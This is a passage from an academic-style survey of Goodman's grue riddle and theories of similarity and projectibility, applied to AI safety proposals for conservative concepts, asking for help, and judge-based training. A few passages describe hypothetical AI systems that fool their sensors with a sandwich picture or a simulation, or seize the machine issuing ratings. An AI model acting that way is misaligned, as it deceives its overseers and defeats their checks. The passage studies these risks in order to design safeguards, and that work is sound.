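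The psychologist Benny Shanon went further in *On the similarity of features* (1988). He argued that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the features in advance and then calculate similarity from them. In one of his examples, several aunts look at a newborn nephew, and each sees a different ancestor's features in his face.

### How people settle on a respect

In *Respects for Similarity*, the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agreed with Goodman that similarity means little until something fixes the respects in which things are compared. But they argued that the act of comparing does much to fix those respects, and in an orderly way.

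In their first experiment, 24 students listed similarities and differences between pairs of drawings, some of which were ambiguous. One looked like a comb with three prongs and an odd bit at the end that could pass for a fourth. Students tended to describe it as having three prongs when it was next to a figure with three clear prongs, and four when it was next to a four-pronged figure. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of about 16 descriptions matched the figure beside it and about 5 matched the alternative. The bias was smaller but still present when students listed only differences.

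In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of pairs of words from 1 to 9. They rated "sunrise" as more similar to "sunbeam" (5.2) than to "sunset" (4.6) when they saw the pairs separately, but as more similar to "sunset" (6.4) than to "sunbeam" (5.7) when all three words appeared together. Complete reversals like this were rare, but opposites generally got higher ratings when they appeared with a third word. A pair of opposites on its own draws attention to the one way in which they differ, and a third word makes it easier to notice what they have in common.

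A smaller result bears more directly on learning from examples. People judged Dobermans to be more like raccoons than like sharks. But other people thought a Doberman more likely to belong in a group with a boar, a lion and a shark than in one with a boar, a lion and a raccoon. Medin and colleagues suggest that the boar, the lion and the shark together draw attention to ferocity, which a Doberman shares. If so, people use the whole set of examples to decide which respect is relevant, rather than comparing a new case with each example in turn.

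This explains how people choose, and it makes "the same kind as these examples" less empty than Goodman suggested. But it doesn't show that they choose correctly. The boar, the lion and the shark are also all wild animals, and a Doberman is not. If the person who assembled the group had wildness in mind, ferocity would be the wrong choice, and the three examples would not reveal the mistake. The experiments also start from features that people already find natural. Nobody comparing two emeralds is likely to mention that both are grue, and the experiments don't explain why.

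Medin and colleagues also dispute Goodman's claim that "similar" becomes superfluous once we name the respect in which things are similar. People often say that two things are similar because they expect them to share properties that nobody has yet identified. Someone who hears only that quaggas are similar to zebras might reasonably guess that quaggas have hooves, and be less sure about stripes, because hooves go along with many other features of a zebra. Medin and colleagues had no data on this example, but it describes a useful inference that doesn't require naming a respect. The inference relies on knowing which features of zebras go together, which a learner with only a few examples may not know.

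They concede that if people's goals, theories and beliefs fix the respects, then those explain the judgment. They also allow that, for complicated categories, whatever selects the respects may provide most of the explanation. Goldstone also takes a moderate position in *The role of similarity in categorization*, arguing that similarity is constrained enough to give at least a partial account of many categories.

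### Similarity in a context, and genuine similarity

Some philosophers think that the psychologists' models answer Goodman's objections to similarity. In their view, he was attacking the old picture of a single space with fixed distances, which ignored context. They say we can instead use a separate scale for each context, with the context determining the features, their salience and the weights. The pilot then has one scale and the spectator another, and each scale gives definite answers. They also point out that any two things share the same number of properties as any other two only if every class of things counts as a property. If the context admits only some classes, the totals can differ.

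They also reply that the group of three discs looks like a mistake only to someone who already has red, blue and yellow in mind. Someone who started from similarity alone would have no earlier list of qualities by which to judge the grouping wrong.

These replies succeed against the claim that similarity is too slippery to define. They are less helpful to a learner, because the context now has to determine what "similar" was supposed to determine. A burrito-maker shown five good burritos and five other objects has not been told which scale to use, and in some contexts, such as choosing a burrito to photograph, being free of poison makes no difference. The reply about the discs doesn't help either if we want the learner to end up with our concept of red.

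Some philosophers distinguish genuine respects of similarity from gerrymandered ones, and the difference might lie in the world itself. Blue is like yellow, and unlike purple, in being either blue or yellow. We could invent any number of such respects, but they seem like cheating, and most people would insist that blue really is more similar to purple. These philosophers say that anything is similar to anything if gerrymandered respects are allowed, but that genuine similarity is much more selective. Green emeralds would then be genuinely alike in colour, while an examined green emerald and a later blue one would be alike only in a gerrymandered respect.

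This is a more careful version of the natural answer to grue, and it may well be true, but it provides no test for which side of the distinction a predicate falls on. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could draw the same distinction and put "green" on the gerrymandered side. Our agreement about blue and purple could reflect how humans see, and the philosopher W. V. Quine held that people are born with a sense of which things are similar.

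Even with a reliable test for excluding grue-like respects, the learner would still have to choose among the genuine ones. Bags can be alike in colour, weight or destination, and the pilot and the passenger disagree about which bags are alike without either of them using a gerrymandered respect. Similarly, the glass of acid and the glass of water really are alike in colour, but the learner would still have to find out that colour is the wrong respect to go by for someone who is thirsty.

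## Whether a tight boundary around the examples avoids the problem

A learner that does not know which similarities matter could require all of them. If the next drink has to match a glass of water in colour, smell and chemistry, it can't be acid, and nobody has to decide beforehand that chemistry is what matters. The same policy might seem to deal with grue, because a learner that cannot choose between "green" and "grue" could accept only things that are both. Yudkowsky's proposal to cover the examples and as little else as possible has a similar appeal.

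Very few things are both green and grue. By Goodman's definition, they are exactly the green things examined before t. If t falls just after the last training example, a learner that accepts only things that are both green and grue will reject every green or blue gem it meets from then on, because the green ones are not grue and the blue ones are not green. This derivation is our own, but it needs only Goodman's definition.

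(The definition has to be Goodman's, which Scorzato also uses. In the popular retelling, nothing that stays green is grue, so there is no overlap at all.)

The difficulty extends beyond colours. For any new case, some predicate, such as "is something other than this case", is true of every example and false of that case. A learner that accepts only what belongs to every kind that fits the examples therefore accepts only the examples. In the number game, 3, 5, 13 and 19 are the only numbers that belong to all of the eight million concepts that fit.

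To accept anything new, the learner has to drop a requirement. In English, the example emeralds are green and were examined before t. Dropping "green" doesn't help, because a new gem still fails the date requirement. Dropping the date leaves "green". A learner that uses Goodman's other language describes the same emeralds as grue and examined before t, drops the date, and is left with "grue". The two learners had the same boundary and relaxed it in the same way, but one now accepts new gems that are green and the other accepts new gems that are blue.

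Choosing whichever predicate covers less can make matters worse. Suppose 1,000 gems remain unexamined, 900 of them green and 100 blue. "Green" covers 900 of these and "grue" only 100, so a learner that picks the narrower predicate should prefer "grue" precisely because most of the gems are green. If we count possible gems instead of actual ones, every green gem has a possible blue counterpart, so neither predicate covers less.

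### The tightest box depends on the axes

Perhaps colours and dates make the problem look stranger than it is. Measured quantities seem to offer a plainer sense of "tight", since we can draw the smallest box that contains the examples. In the following examples, which are also our own, x is the number of spoonfuls of beans in a burrito, y is the number of spoonfuls of rice, and each burrito is written as (x, y). One cook describes burritos by x and y, and another by the total x + y and the difference x − y. Each description contains all the information in the other.

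| Examples | Smallest box in x and y | Smallest box in x + y and x − y | New case | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) | x from 1 to 3, y from 1 to 3 | total from 2 to 6, difference 0 | (1,3) | in | out |
| (0,0), (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) | x from 0 to 2, y from 0 to 2 | total from 0 to 4, difference from −2 to 2 | (3,1) | out | in |

The burrito (1,3) has a total of 4, which is in range, but its difference of −2 puts it outside the second cook's box, because the first three examples all have a difference of 0. With the second set of examples, the burrito (3,1) has a total of 4 and a difference of 2, so it just fits in the second cook's box, although it has more beans than any example. Neither cook is more cautious in general. The second cook's box is tighter than the first cook's with the first set of examples, but covers twice the area with the second set.

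A learner could try to avoid this by accepting only the points that lie inside every such box, for every way of mixing x and y into a pair of axes. That leaves the smallest region containing the examples that has no dents or holes, which mathematicians call the *convex hull*. For the three examples it is the segment from (1,1) to (3,3), and for the four it is the square between them. This is progress, because both cooks would agree on these regions.

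But the hull depends on which lines count as straight. Suppose a third cook keeps x and replaces y with

y′ = y − 8(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3, so the three examples have the same coordinates as before. The third cook joins them with a line that is straight in x and y′. When x is 1.5, the extra term is 3, so this line passes through the burrito (1.5, 4.5) and misses (1.5, 1.5), which the other cooks accept. If we keep only the burritos on both lines, we are left with the three examples.

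Practical systems tend to use a *probability density* instead of a box. The density measures how thickly cases cluster around a point, and the system flags new cases where the density is low. The density also depends on how the cases are described. Suppose square tiles have sides between 1 and 3 centimetres, with every length equally likely. No tile is more typical than any other when we describe them by side length, but when we describe them by area, the density near 1 square centimetre is three times the density near 9, so the large tiles look more unusual.

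Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that under mild conditions a reversible change of description can make the density the same everywhere, so that no case stands out. Another such change can give each point any density we choose while altering only one coordinate. More data would not help, because these results hold even for a learner that knows the true density exactly. They conclude that people who use density-based methods to detect anomalies should state the prior knowledge they rely on.

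Comparing two densities is safer. The physics review *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a change of description multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one by the other. A learner could ask how much more common a case is among burritos than among things in general. But it would need a good sample of things in general. With five burritos and five other objects, none of them poisonous, the learner can't estimate how common poison is in either group, and for a poisoned burrito it would in effect be dividing zero by zero.

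### A grue-like burrito

We can build a grue-like predicate for Yudkowsky's example. Suppose people made all five of the example burritos. Call something a *durrito* if it is a wholesome burrito made by a person or a poisoned burrito made by a machine. All five burritos are durritos and none of the five other objects is, so "durrito" fits the training set as well as "wholesome burrito" does. The two predicates disagree about every burrito that a machine could make, wholesome or poisoned. A machine that had to satisfy both could never cook anything acceptable, because only burritos made by people satisfy both.

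Requiring a narrow concept does not exclude "durrito", which replaces each wholesome burrito that a machine could make with the same burrito with poison added. The proposal has to rely instead on its requirement that the concept be simple, and "durrito" does have the longer definition in English. But we can also define a *wurrito*, which is a poisoned burrito made by a person or a wholesome one made by a machine. In a language that takes these two words as primitive, a wholesome burrito has to be defined as "a durrito made by a person or a wurrito made by a machine". Which concept is simpler therefore depends on a choice of predicates, which the tight boundary was supposed to make unnecessary.

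The same thing happens in the number game without any invented words. In a language with no word for primes, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" would be shorter than a description of the primes between 3 and 19.

Yudkowsky comes close to granting this. On Arbital, he considers a safeguard that defines conservatism relative to the AI's "current world-model and conceptual language". Under this definition, a case would be exceptional if it were the only apparently conservative one with some special property that the AI was looking for. He worries that any event the AI plans is already special in one way, because the AI planned it. "Durrito" relies on the same fact. The sixth burrito has to differ from the first five in who made it, and the learner needs some way to know that this difference is harmless while a difference in toxins is not.

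A real system would probably never use the concept of durritos. If it had already learned a great deal about food, it would presumably have a concept of poison instead. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson remarks that if we define our primitive concepts "against the grain of the world", we shouldn't be surprised when we make wrong predictions. People who learn from a few examples also seem to favour small hypotheses, and they too begin with a stock of predicates. It is therefore reasonable to expect a conservative learner to do better than the worst case. But its predicates come from earlier learning, and the tight boundary will be only as good as those predicates.

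### Drawing the boundary around causes

Yudkowsky's boundary is meant to enclose burritos and not images of them, which is a considerable gain when the poison is invisible.

Taylor and colleagues consider a similar case in which a system must put a sandwich in a room. They start from a state of the world in which there is certainly a sandwich, and have the system aim for similar states. They need a function that reduces each state to a short list of numbers so that states can be compared. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and also fools the person in the room. At that moment, its sensor readings are the same as for a real sandwich. If the list must also predict later observations, it will differ from the list for a real sandwich, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

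Now suppose the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulation that always shows a sandwich, wherever the camera moves. Later observations no longer reveal the trick. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the numbers to change slowly over time, so that the state just after the switch cannot look very different from the state just before it, when the system could still have checked the room. This might work, but each repair requires another decision about which differences between states should count.

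Causes also have more than one description. The amounts of beans and rice affect the burrito's weight, and we can describe the same effect using their total and their difference. The philosopher Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that neither set is the correct one. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It then examines how far we could choose between the sets by asking which variables we can intervene on, or which give the simpler causal system.

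The problem is harder for a machine that has to find the causes itself. Without suitable supervision or inductive biases, it faces infinitely many spurious solutions, according to *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025). Even in the most favourable case that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes, the machine recovers each variable only up to a relabelling and a reversible change of scale. Changing from side to area is one such change of scale, so the machine could find the right causes and still leave it unsettled which tiles are unusual.

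### Asking a person about doubtful cases

A system can also refer doubtful cases to a person. Yudkowsky imagines a burrito-making system whose best plan by other standards is to assemble the burrito with a nanomachine. The system would flag this step as unusual and show it to the user before acting. The user can then supply a label that was missing from the training set, which redrawing the boundary could not do.

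The system still has to recognise the step as doubtful. Taylor and colleagues discuss one method for this, *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") *learning*. The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks. If it had kept both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness", a bright picture of an American tank would have made it ask.

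A KWIK learner's questions depend on which hypotheses it considers. If it keeps every concept that fits the answers in the number game, those concepts split evenly on every open number, so it has to ask about all 23, as we would expect from the counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). If it keeps only the four guesses from the start of the game, it confidently rejects every even number and asks about the remaining odd ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could be the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. With all four guesses, that set is 3, 5, 13 and 19. If we remove the guess "only these four", it grows to include 7, 11 and 17. KWIK learning also needs a correct hypothesis among those it considers, and efficient methods exist only for simple families of hypotheses.

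Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help is not enough in general. In their proof, the learner receives a stream of random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses one of two actions for each, with the option of asking a mentor who always acts safely. They divide the interval into many sections, so that knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner choose in another. A learner that asks less and less often leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess there. Over a long enough run, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

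They also show that the rate of asking and the extra risk from acting without the mentor can both fall towards zero, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a family that a learner could master if mistakes did no lasting harm. The learner asks whenever a new case is too far from the familiar ones. This relies on an assumption they call *local generalization*, that an action the mentor takes in one case is nearly as good in a similar case, with distance measuring similarity.

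Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to an agent whose actions change its later situation. They defend the assumption with a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. They say that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest familiar case. This requires much less than a complete list of poisons, but the distance has to reflect the danger. If it ignores toxins, a poisoned burrito can be at distance zero from a good one, and the agent won't ask for help.

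### Letting designers choose the features

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) defend a version of the idea that designers should choose the features. They propose that a learner observes the world through distinguished features, such as sights and sounds, and should prefer *sparse* hypotheses, which depend on as few features as possible. In their model of grue, the features are the time and whether the gem is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the type of gem. The grue version, which swaps the colours at a certain time, depends on both features, so the learner rejects it.

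They also prove that preferring sparse hypotheses can help with new cases from a different source. Given enough training examples, a sparse hypothesis that fits them all will, with high probability, do well on the new cases if these resemble the old ones in the features that the learned hypothesis or the true one uses. All other features can change arbitrarily. Suppose every training photograph of a cat or dog has a red pixel in the top left corner. A network could in principle learn to swap its answers when the pixel is yellow, but a learner that prefers sparse hypotheses would ignore the pixel.

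But a learner that prefers sparse hypotheses is more likely to accept the poisoned burrito. Toxin, like the red pixel, was constant in the training set, so the sparsest hypothesis ignores both. The theorem doesn't protect against this error, because the true concept depends on toxin and the new cases differ from the old ones in that feature. A conservative learner that held every constant feature fixed would reject the poisoned burrito, but it would also wrongly reject a photograph of a dog with a yellow pixel. To get both cases right, the learner has to know which constant features matter, and it cannot learn this from the examples.

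The features also have to be the right ones. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the axes may be arbitrary, and they prove a second version of the theorem that still works when someone mixes features by adding and subtracting, as the second cook did. This version does not cover a grue-like mixture, which replaces "emerald or sapphire" with a feature that has the same value before the given time and the opposite value afterwards. In these terms the grue hypothesis needs one feature and the ordinary hypothesis needs two.

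Taylor and colleagues consider having a program find the important features of the examples, then generating new objects that resemble the examples only in those features. They note that such a program may accept weird objects as good matches. They are also unsure whether "conservative concepts" are a natural kind.

### Christiano's two cases

Christiano thought the proposal conflated two problems. In the first, which he felt hopeless about, we hope the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as we intended. In the second, we have a process for identifying burritos that we could actually run on any candidate, and "burrito" means whatever that process would accept given enough time. We then only need to keep the AI from making mistakes about the process.

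He argued that the second problem needs no special theory of conservative concepts, because training could produce the caution. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, then an AI that is rewarded when its products pass the test can learn it and make only things that fit it.

This changes Goodman's problem, because the test now determines which burritos belong to the kind, so the examples don't have to. If the AI guesses wrong about the sixth burrito, we can find out. But the AI still has to predict the test's verdict on burritos that nobody checks, so it could learn a grue-like rule such as "wholesome if checked, poisoned if not". Choosing at random which burritos to check, without letting the AI know in advance, would make that rule hard to follow.

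Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build the test. He thought it would be much easier to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define an ideal criterion that covers every poison people could detect. He also asked whether the AI could seize control of the machine that issues the ratings, or use poisons its builders did not know about.

Christiano replied that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more capable than the burrito-maker, though he was not certain. If the judge checks about one burrito in a hundred, it can spend fifty times as much effort on each one it checks as the maker does, and total effort rises by only half. He still said that the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. Taylor and colleagues suggest taking the difficulty seriously because a program can copy passages from a novel more easily than a cleverer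 reader can detect the copying.

The test also needs its own list of what to check for. If its builders forget to include ricin, a burrito containing ricin will pass, and an AI that predicts the test's results perfectly may keep making such burritos.

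## Philosophical accounts of which predicates are projectible

Goodman gave his own answer in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He had found no difference between "green" and "grue" in their form or meaning, so he looked at how people had used the two words.

### Entrenchment

In Goodman's vocabulary, people *actually project* a hypothesis when they adopt it after finding some of its instances true and before examining the rest. The hypothesis is *supported* if the examined cases include an instance of it, *violated* if they include a counterexample, and *exhausted* if no cases remain to examine.

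His rule compares hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. When two of them conflict, we look at how well entrenched their predicates are. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, summarises the rule for hypotheses of the form "all F are G". The projectible hypothesis has a much better entrenched predicate in one of the two places, and a predicate at least as well entrenched as its rival's in the other. For the emeralds, the rule works like this:

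1. The emeralds examined so far support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".
2. Neither is violated, and neither is exhausted while some emeralds remain unexamined.
3. They conflict about the remaining emeralds.
4. Both have "emerald" in the first place. In the second place, people have projected "green" countless times and "grue" hardly ever, so "all emeralds are green" is the projectible one.

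The rule can also handle hypotheses with odd subject terms. Suppose every rose examined so far has been red. "All emeroses are grue" implies that roses examined after t will be blue, which conflicts with "all roses are red". "Rose" is better entrenched than "emerose", and "red" is better entrenched than "grue", so the rule favors the second hypothesis.

Goodman thought that the extensions of words, rather than the words themselves, become entrenched, so a French speaker who projects "vert" adds to the entrenchment of "green". Inventing a short word for the men in a particular room does not entrench that class, because people have rarely generalised about it under any name.

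Goodman's rule allows scientists to project new predicates, as they had to when "radioactive" was introduced. Entrenchment only decides between conflicting hypotheses, so a new predicate is acceptable until it conflicts with a better entrenched one. It can also inherit some entrenchment through an *overhypothesis*, a more general hypothesis about which hypotheses to expect.

Goodman explained this with bags of marbles. Suppose we have emptied many bags from a stack, and each held marbles of a single colour, though the colour varied between bags. We then draw one red marble from a new bag, B. Nobody has projected "marble in bag B" before, but we already have good support for the overhypothesis "every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour". "Bagful in the stack" applies to the whole collection of marbles in bag B, so Goodman calls it a *parent* of "marble in bag B". If people have often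 projected the parent, the new predicate becomes somewhat more projectible. One red marble is then a good reason to expect the others in the bag to be red. Experimenters have since tested whether people learn in this way.

Overhypotheses still depend on entrenchment. The philosopher Joseph Ullian suggested that people who grew up with "grue" would compare things by "schmolor" instead of colour. Every bag emptied before t was uniform in both colour and schmolor, so Goodman has to appeal to entrenchment again, this time of "uniform in colour", to prefer the overhypothesis about colour.

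### Objections to entrenchment

Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, used counterexamples to argue that the theory fails. Some count against the whole theory and others against essential parts of it.

The number game also poses a problem for entrenchment. The guesses "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19" differ on whether 9 is included, and both "odd" and "prime" are well entrenched. If neither is much better entrenched than the other, the rule gives no reason to prefer either guess. If "odd" does have the longer history, because children learn it first, that still seems a poor reason to think that 9 is in the other player's concept. Entrenchment excludes strange predicates, but a learner often has to choose between two ordinary ones.

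Many philosophers dismiss the theory for a different reason. A history of usage seems to them too accidental to explain why we are right to project "green". Dorst thinks they have misunderstood Goodman, who had set aside the demand for such an explanation and wanted only an informative description of the inductions we accept. Goodman held that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones".

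Dorst also finds an argument for the theory in Goodman's reply to Barker and Achinstein, who had proposed that a projectible predicate is one that a single picture can represent. A patch of green paint represents "green", but "grue" seems to need green paint for things before t and blue paint for things after. Goodman answered that one patch of black and white cross-hatching could represent "grue". If we object that nobody represents colours that way, we are relying on custom, and Goodman concluded that we might as well rely on the customary predicates directly. Dorst shows how to use the same reply against many other criteria, since each gives the right answer only if we understand its words in the usual way.

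However, we cannot use Goodman's test to show that it will remain reliable. Dorst calls a hypothesis "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before t, or unprojectible and the time is after t. Up to now, every hypothesis that has passed the test has been both projectible and protoprojectible. We could justify using the test after t by saying that "projectible" is the better entrenched word, but that answer already uses the test. Dorst does not consider this a crippling problem.

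He presses much harder on the question of how anyone knows what has become entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to classes, so we have to know which class people meant when they said "green". Pointing doesn't tell us, because everything green that people point to before t is also grue. They could add a description, but we can interpret its words in more than one way too.

Dorst compares this with a puzzle from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the puzzle, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All their earlier sums fit both meanings. They might explain that adding means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count"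 in the same way.

Goodman could reply that every explanation has to assume something, and that we may assume we speak the same language. Dorst finds it arbitrary to accept this while questioning whether we know which classes matter in nature, because the same argument casts doubt on whether we know which classes our neighbours are talking about. Goodman could instead rely only on each person's own history of projection. But if only usage distinguishes "green" from "grue", it is hard to see what makes it true that someone used one and not the other.

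Few people will conclude that nobody knows what "green" means, and Dorst leaves open whether we should accept the premises that lead to this. The argument is still a problem for Goodman, because if we know that our neighbours mean green by "green", we must know it from something besides the record of what they have called green. Whatever that is might settle which predicates to project without any help from entrenchment. Pretraining on human text leaves the same gap for language models, because it gives them a record of which words people have projected but doesn't directly show which classes those words refer to.

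### Innate similarity

People are born with similar minds and eyes, so children who have heard "green" applied to a few things go on to apply it in roughly the same way.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learners need an innate ordering of hypotheses, which determines which ones they try first. Putnam replied that no innate ordering is needed. Goodman agreed with Putnam, and called our predicates the result of "chance choices sanctified by habit".

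A single learner could perhaps start by choosing a concept at random, but it is harder to explain how two learners would agree. Suppose two players of the number game each pick at random from the roughly eight million concepts that fit the seven answers. They will agree about any given number the answers leave open only half the time, and about all 23 such numbers only once in more than eight million games. Children learn to apply "green" to new things as their parents do, after far fewer examples than a random start would require.

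W. V. Quine took the opposite view in "Natural Kinds" (1969). In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine thought an animal must have some such sense of similarity before it can learn anything, because otherwise it would have no reason to treat one new stimulus as more like the old one than another.

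He used natural selection to explain why this sense works as well as it does. In a passage in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he described it as presumably a product of evolution, so far as it matches regularities in nature and makes our simple predictions succeed. Animals that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would have left fewer descendants.

Goodman objected that "green" and "grue" would have been equally useful up to now. If t is still in the future, an animal that expected grue leaves would have behaved exactly like one that expected green leaves, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. He also argued, as Dorst explains, that an innate disposition to pick out green things would have to respond to some feature of those things. That feature would then be the criterion of projectibility, and the disposition would be unnecessary.

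Quine's defenders have a good reply to the first objection. Selection acts on bodies, and an animal that tracked "grue" would need resources to build something like the clock in Putnam's instrument. Many grue-like predicates have also already failed, because an animal that projected a switch from green to blue on any past date would have started making mistakes when that date arrived. This explains fairly well why we have eyes and habits suited to "green". But to conclude that predicates with future dates will also fail, we have to project from past dates to future ones. Mathematicians have proved, in a general setting, that past success cannot by itself justify a bias.

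Evolution also prepared us for some distinctions much better than others. We cannot sense the botulinum in a burrito, for example. Quine thought that people revise their kinds as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces our innate, animal sense of similarity with standards drawn from theory. Colour, for instance, strikes us immediately but matters little in physics. Quine was also less attached to natural kinds than the title of his essay suggests. In a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, he wrote that relative similarity is objective but natural kinds are not.

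John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considered how Quine's essay applies to robots. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, McCarthy (1987) wrote that some philosophical problems must be solved before AI can succeed and others must be evaded, and he counted this problem among those to evade.

In Hempel's puzzle about ravens, a black raven confirms "all ravens are black". A green leaf is an instance of the logically equivalent "all non-black things are non-ravens", yet it hardly seems to be evidence about ravens. Quine's solution was that the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible, so "non-black" and "non-raven" may be unfit for induction even though "black" and "raven" are fit. McCarthy pointed out that a baby never meets this problem, because its language is too simple to express the sentence about non-black things. A robot could likewise form its generalisations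 in a restricted language that may not contain that sentence. It would also have a richer language with full logic, in which it could reason about the sentences of the restricted one.

The proposal would work in the easy cases, because a robot can't project "grue" if its restricted language can't express it. But the robot also couldn't project "poisonous" if the designers left that out. McCarthy acknowledged that what should go into the restricted language was an open question. He thought babies had built-in prejudices that designers could copy, but he doubted that colour was among the main ones, since children are slow to learn colour words and find "apple" easier than "yellow". He suspected that babies can pick out individual objects long before they have any language.

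### Natural properties

Quine's later standard comes from science, which raises the possibility that the world itself determines which predicates are projectible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that does not depend on humans. Chemical elements are the usual examples, and many philosophers hold that the existence of such kinds justifies scientific inference.

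This gives a sensible account of Goodman's first contrast. All copper has the same atomic structure, which makes it conduct electricity, whereas men in a room have no shared structure that makes them third sons. But besides knowing that the subject is a natural kind, we need to know which of its properties depend on what makes it a kind. Beryl is a natural kind too, but its colour depends on impurities, so a green beryl is weak evidence about the colour of the next one.

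David Lewis extended the idea from kinds to properties in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He accepted that every class of things, however odd, has a corresponding property, so being grue is as genuine a property as being green. But he held that a small minority of properties are *perfectly natural*, and that things resemble one another by sharing them. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how directly we can define them from the perfectly natural ones. Being green is far from perfectly natural, but it is more natural than being grue. The course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* present the corresponding reply to Goodman, that inductive inferences are reliable only when we restrict them to properties that are in some sense natural.

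Earlier attempts to prefer predicates with short definitions failed because "grue" has a short definition in a language that treats it as a basic word. Lewis avoids this problem by measuring every definition from the same set of perfectly natural properties, which do not depend on language. A community could make "grue" a basic word, but that would not make being grue any more natural.

Lewis also applied the idea to Kripke's puzzle. If two interpretations fit everything a person has said and done, we should prefer the one that gives their words the more natural meaning, so "plus" means addition and "green" means green. That would also answer Dorst's question about how we can know what has become entrenched. But this answer relies on natural properties, and once we rely on those, we have little need for Goodman's theory.

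Lewis could say that physics is our best guide to which properties are natural, since physicists look for a short list of properties that explains everything else. Someone who had translated all of physics into grue terms would get a different list from the same observations. Norton thinks a complete translation describes the same world in other words. Lewis would have to say that one of the two lists is correct, even though no experiment could show which.

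A more practical difficulty with burritos is that a learner looking for the most natural boundary around its examples might make no exception for poisons, which can have very little in common chemically. Botulinum toxin and ricin are proteins, while iodine-131 is a radioactive form of an element that people need in their diet. We group them together because of what they do to human bodies, and "safe to eat" is a useful predicate mainly because it concerns what humans can eat.

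### How the examples were collected

Frank Jackson (1975) instead traced the problem to the relation between the examined cases and how we came to examine them. Someone who has seen lobsters only on plates has seen only red ones. They should not conclude that lobsters in the sea are red, because cooking turned the ones on the plates red. "Red" is an ordinary predicate, so a list of bad predicates would not prevent this mistake.

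Jackson's condition, as Dorst presents it, applies when every examined F is G and also has some further property H. "All F are G" is not projectible if we know that the examined Fs would not have been G if they had not been H. In the lobster example, F is "lobster", G is "red" and H is "cooked".

Now let F be "emerald", G "grue" and H "examined before t". An emerald that we examined before t would still have been green if nobody had examined it by then, but it would not have been grue, because a green thing is grue only if it is examined before t. The examined emeralds are therefore grue only because we examined them before t, so "all emeralds are grue" is not projectible. "All emeralds are green" passes the same test, since their colour does not depend on when anyone examines them.

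Godfrey-Smith's *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003) defends a related view that ties the riddle to a problem statisticians already worry about, samples in which the method of collection has affected the result. Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (2021) describes this family of answers as among the most popular.

Warren explains that Jackson's version depends on what we know about how the examined things would have been, while Godfrey-Smith's depends on what is true. This difference matters for learners. In the tank parable, all the photographs of Soviet tanks were bright, but only because someone took them in sunny weather. On Godfrey-Smith's version, it was a mistake from the start to project "bright". On Jackson's version, the researchers had no reason yet to reject the hypothesis, because they did not know that the photographs would otherwise have been darker.

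A learner with the right information could use this account to find some unintended dimensions. The five example burritos were all safe partly because the cooks were trying not to poison anyone. If they had come from a source that didn't avoid poison, some might not have been safe. So their safety is a poor reason to expect a machine's burrito to be safe, unless the machine avoids poison as well. The account also deals with "durrito", which applies to wholesome burritos made by people and poisoned ones made by machines. If a machine had made one of the five to the same recipe, that burrito would still have been wholesome, so it would not have been a durrito.

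It also applies to the number game. The largest number known to be in the concept is 19, but that may be only because the player asked about small numbers. Asking about larger ones might have revealed larger members. The fact that every known member lies between 3 and 19 is therefore weak evidence that the concept stops there. A cautious learner might still decline to include numbers above 19, but its reason would be that it had not checked them, not that it had evidence against them.

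One of Dorst's two objections to Jackson's condition concerns how we decide what would have happened. On the standard theory, which is also Lewis's, we consider the possible situation most similar to the real one in which nobody examined the emerald before t, and ask what colour the emerald is there. Most of us would say it is green. Someone who grew up using "grue" might instead think the most similar situation is one in which the emerald is still grue, and therefore blue. So we need the ordinary sense of "similar" before we can apply Jackson's condition.

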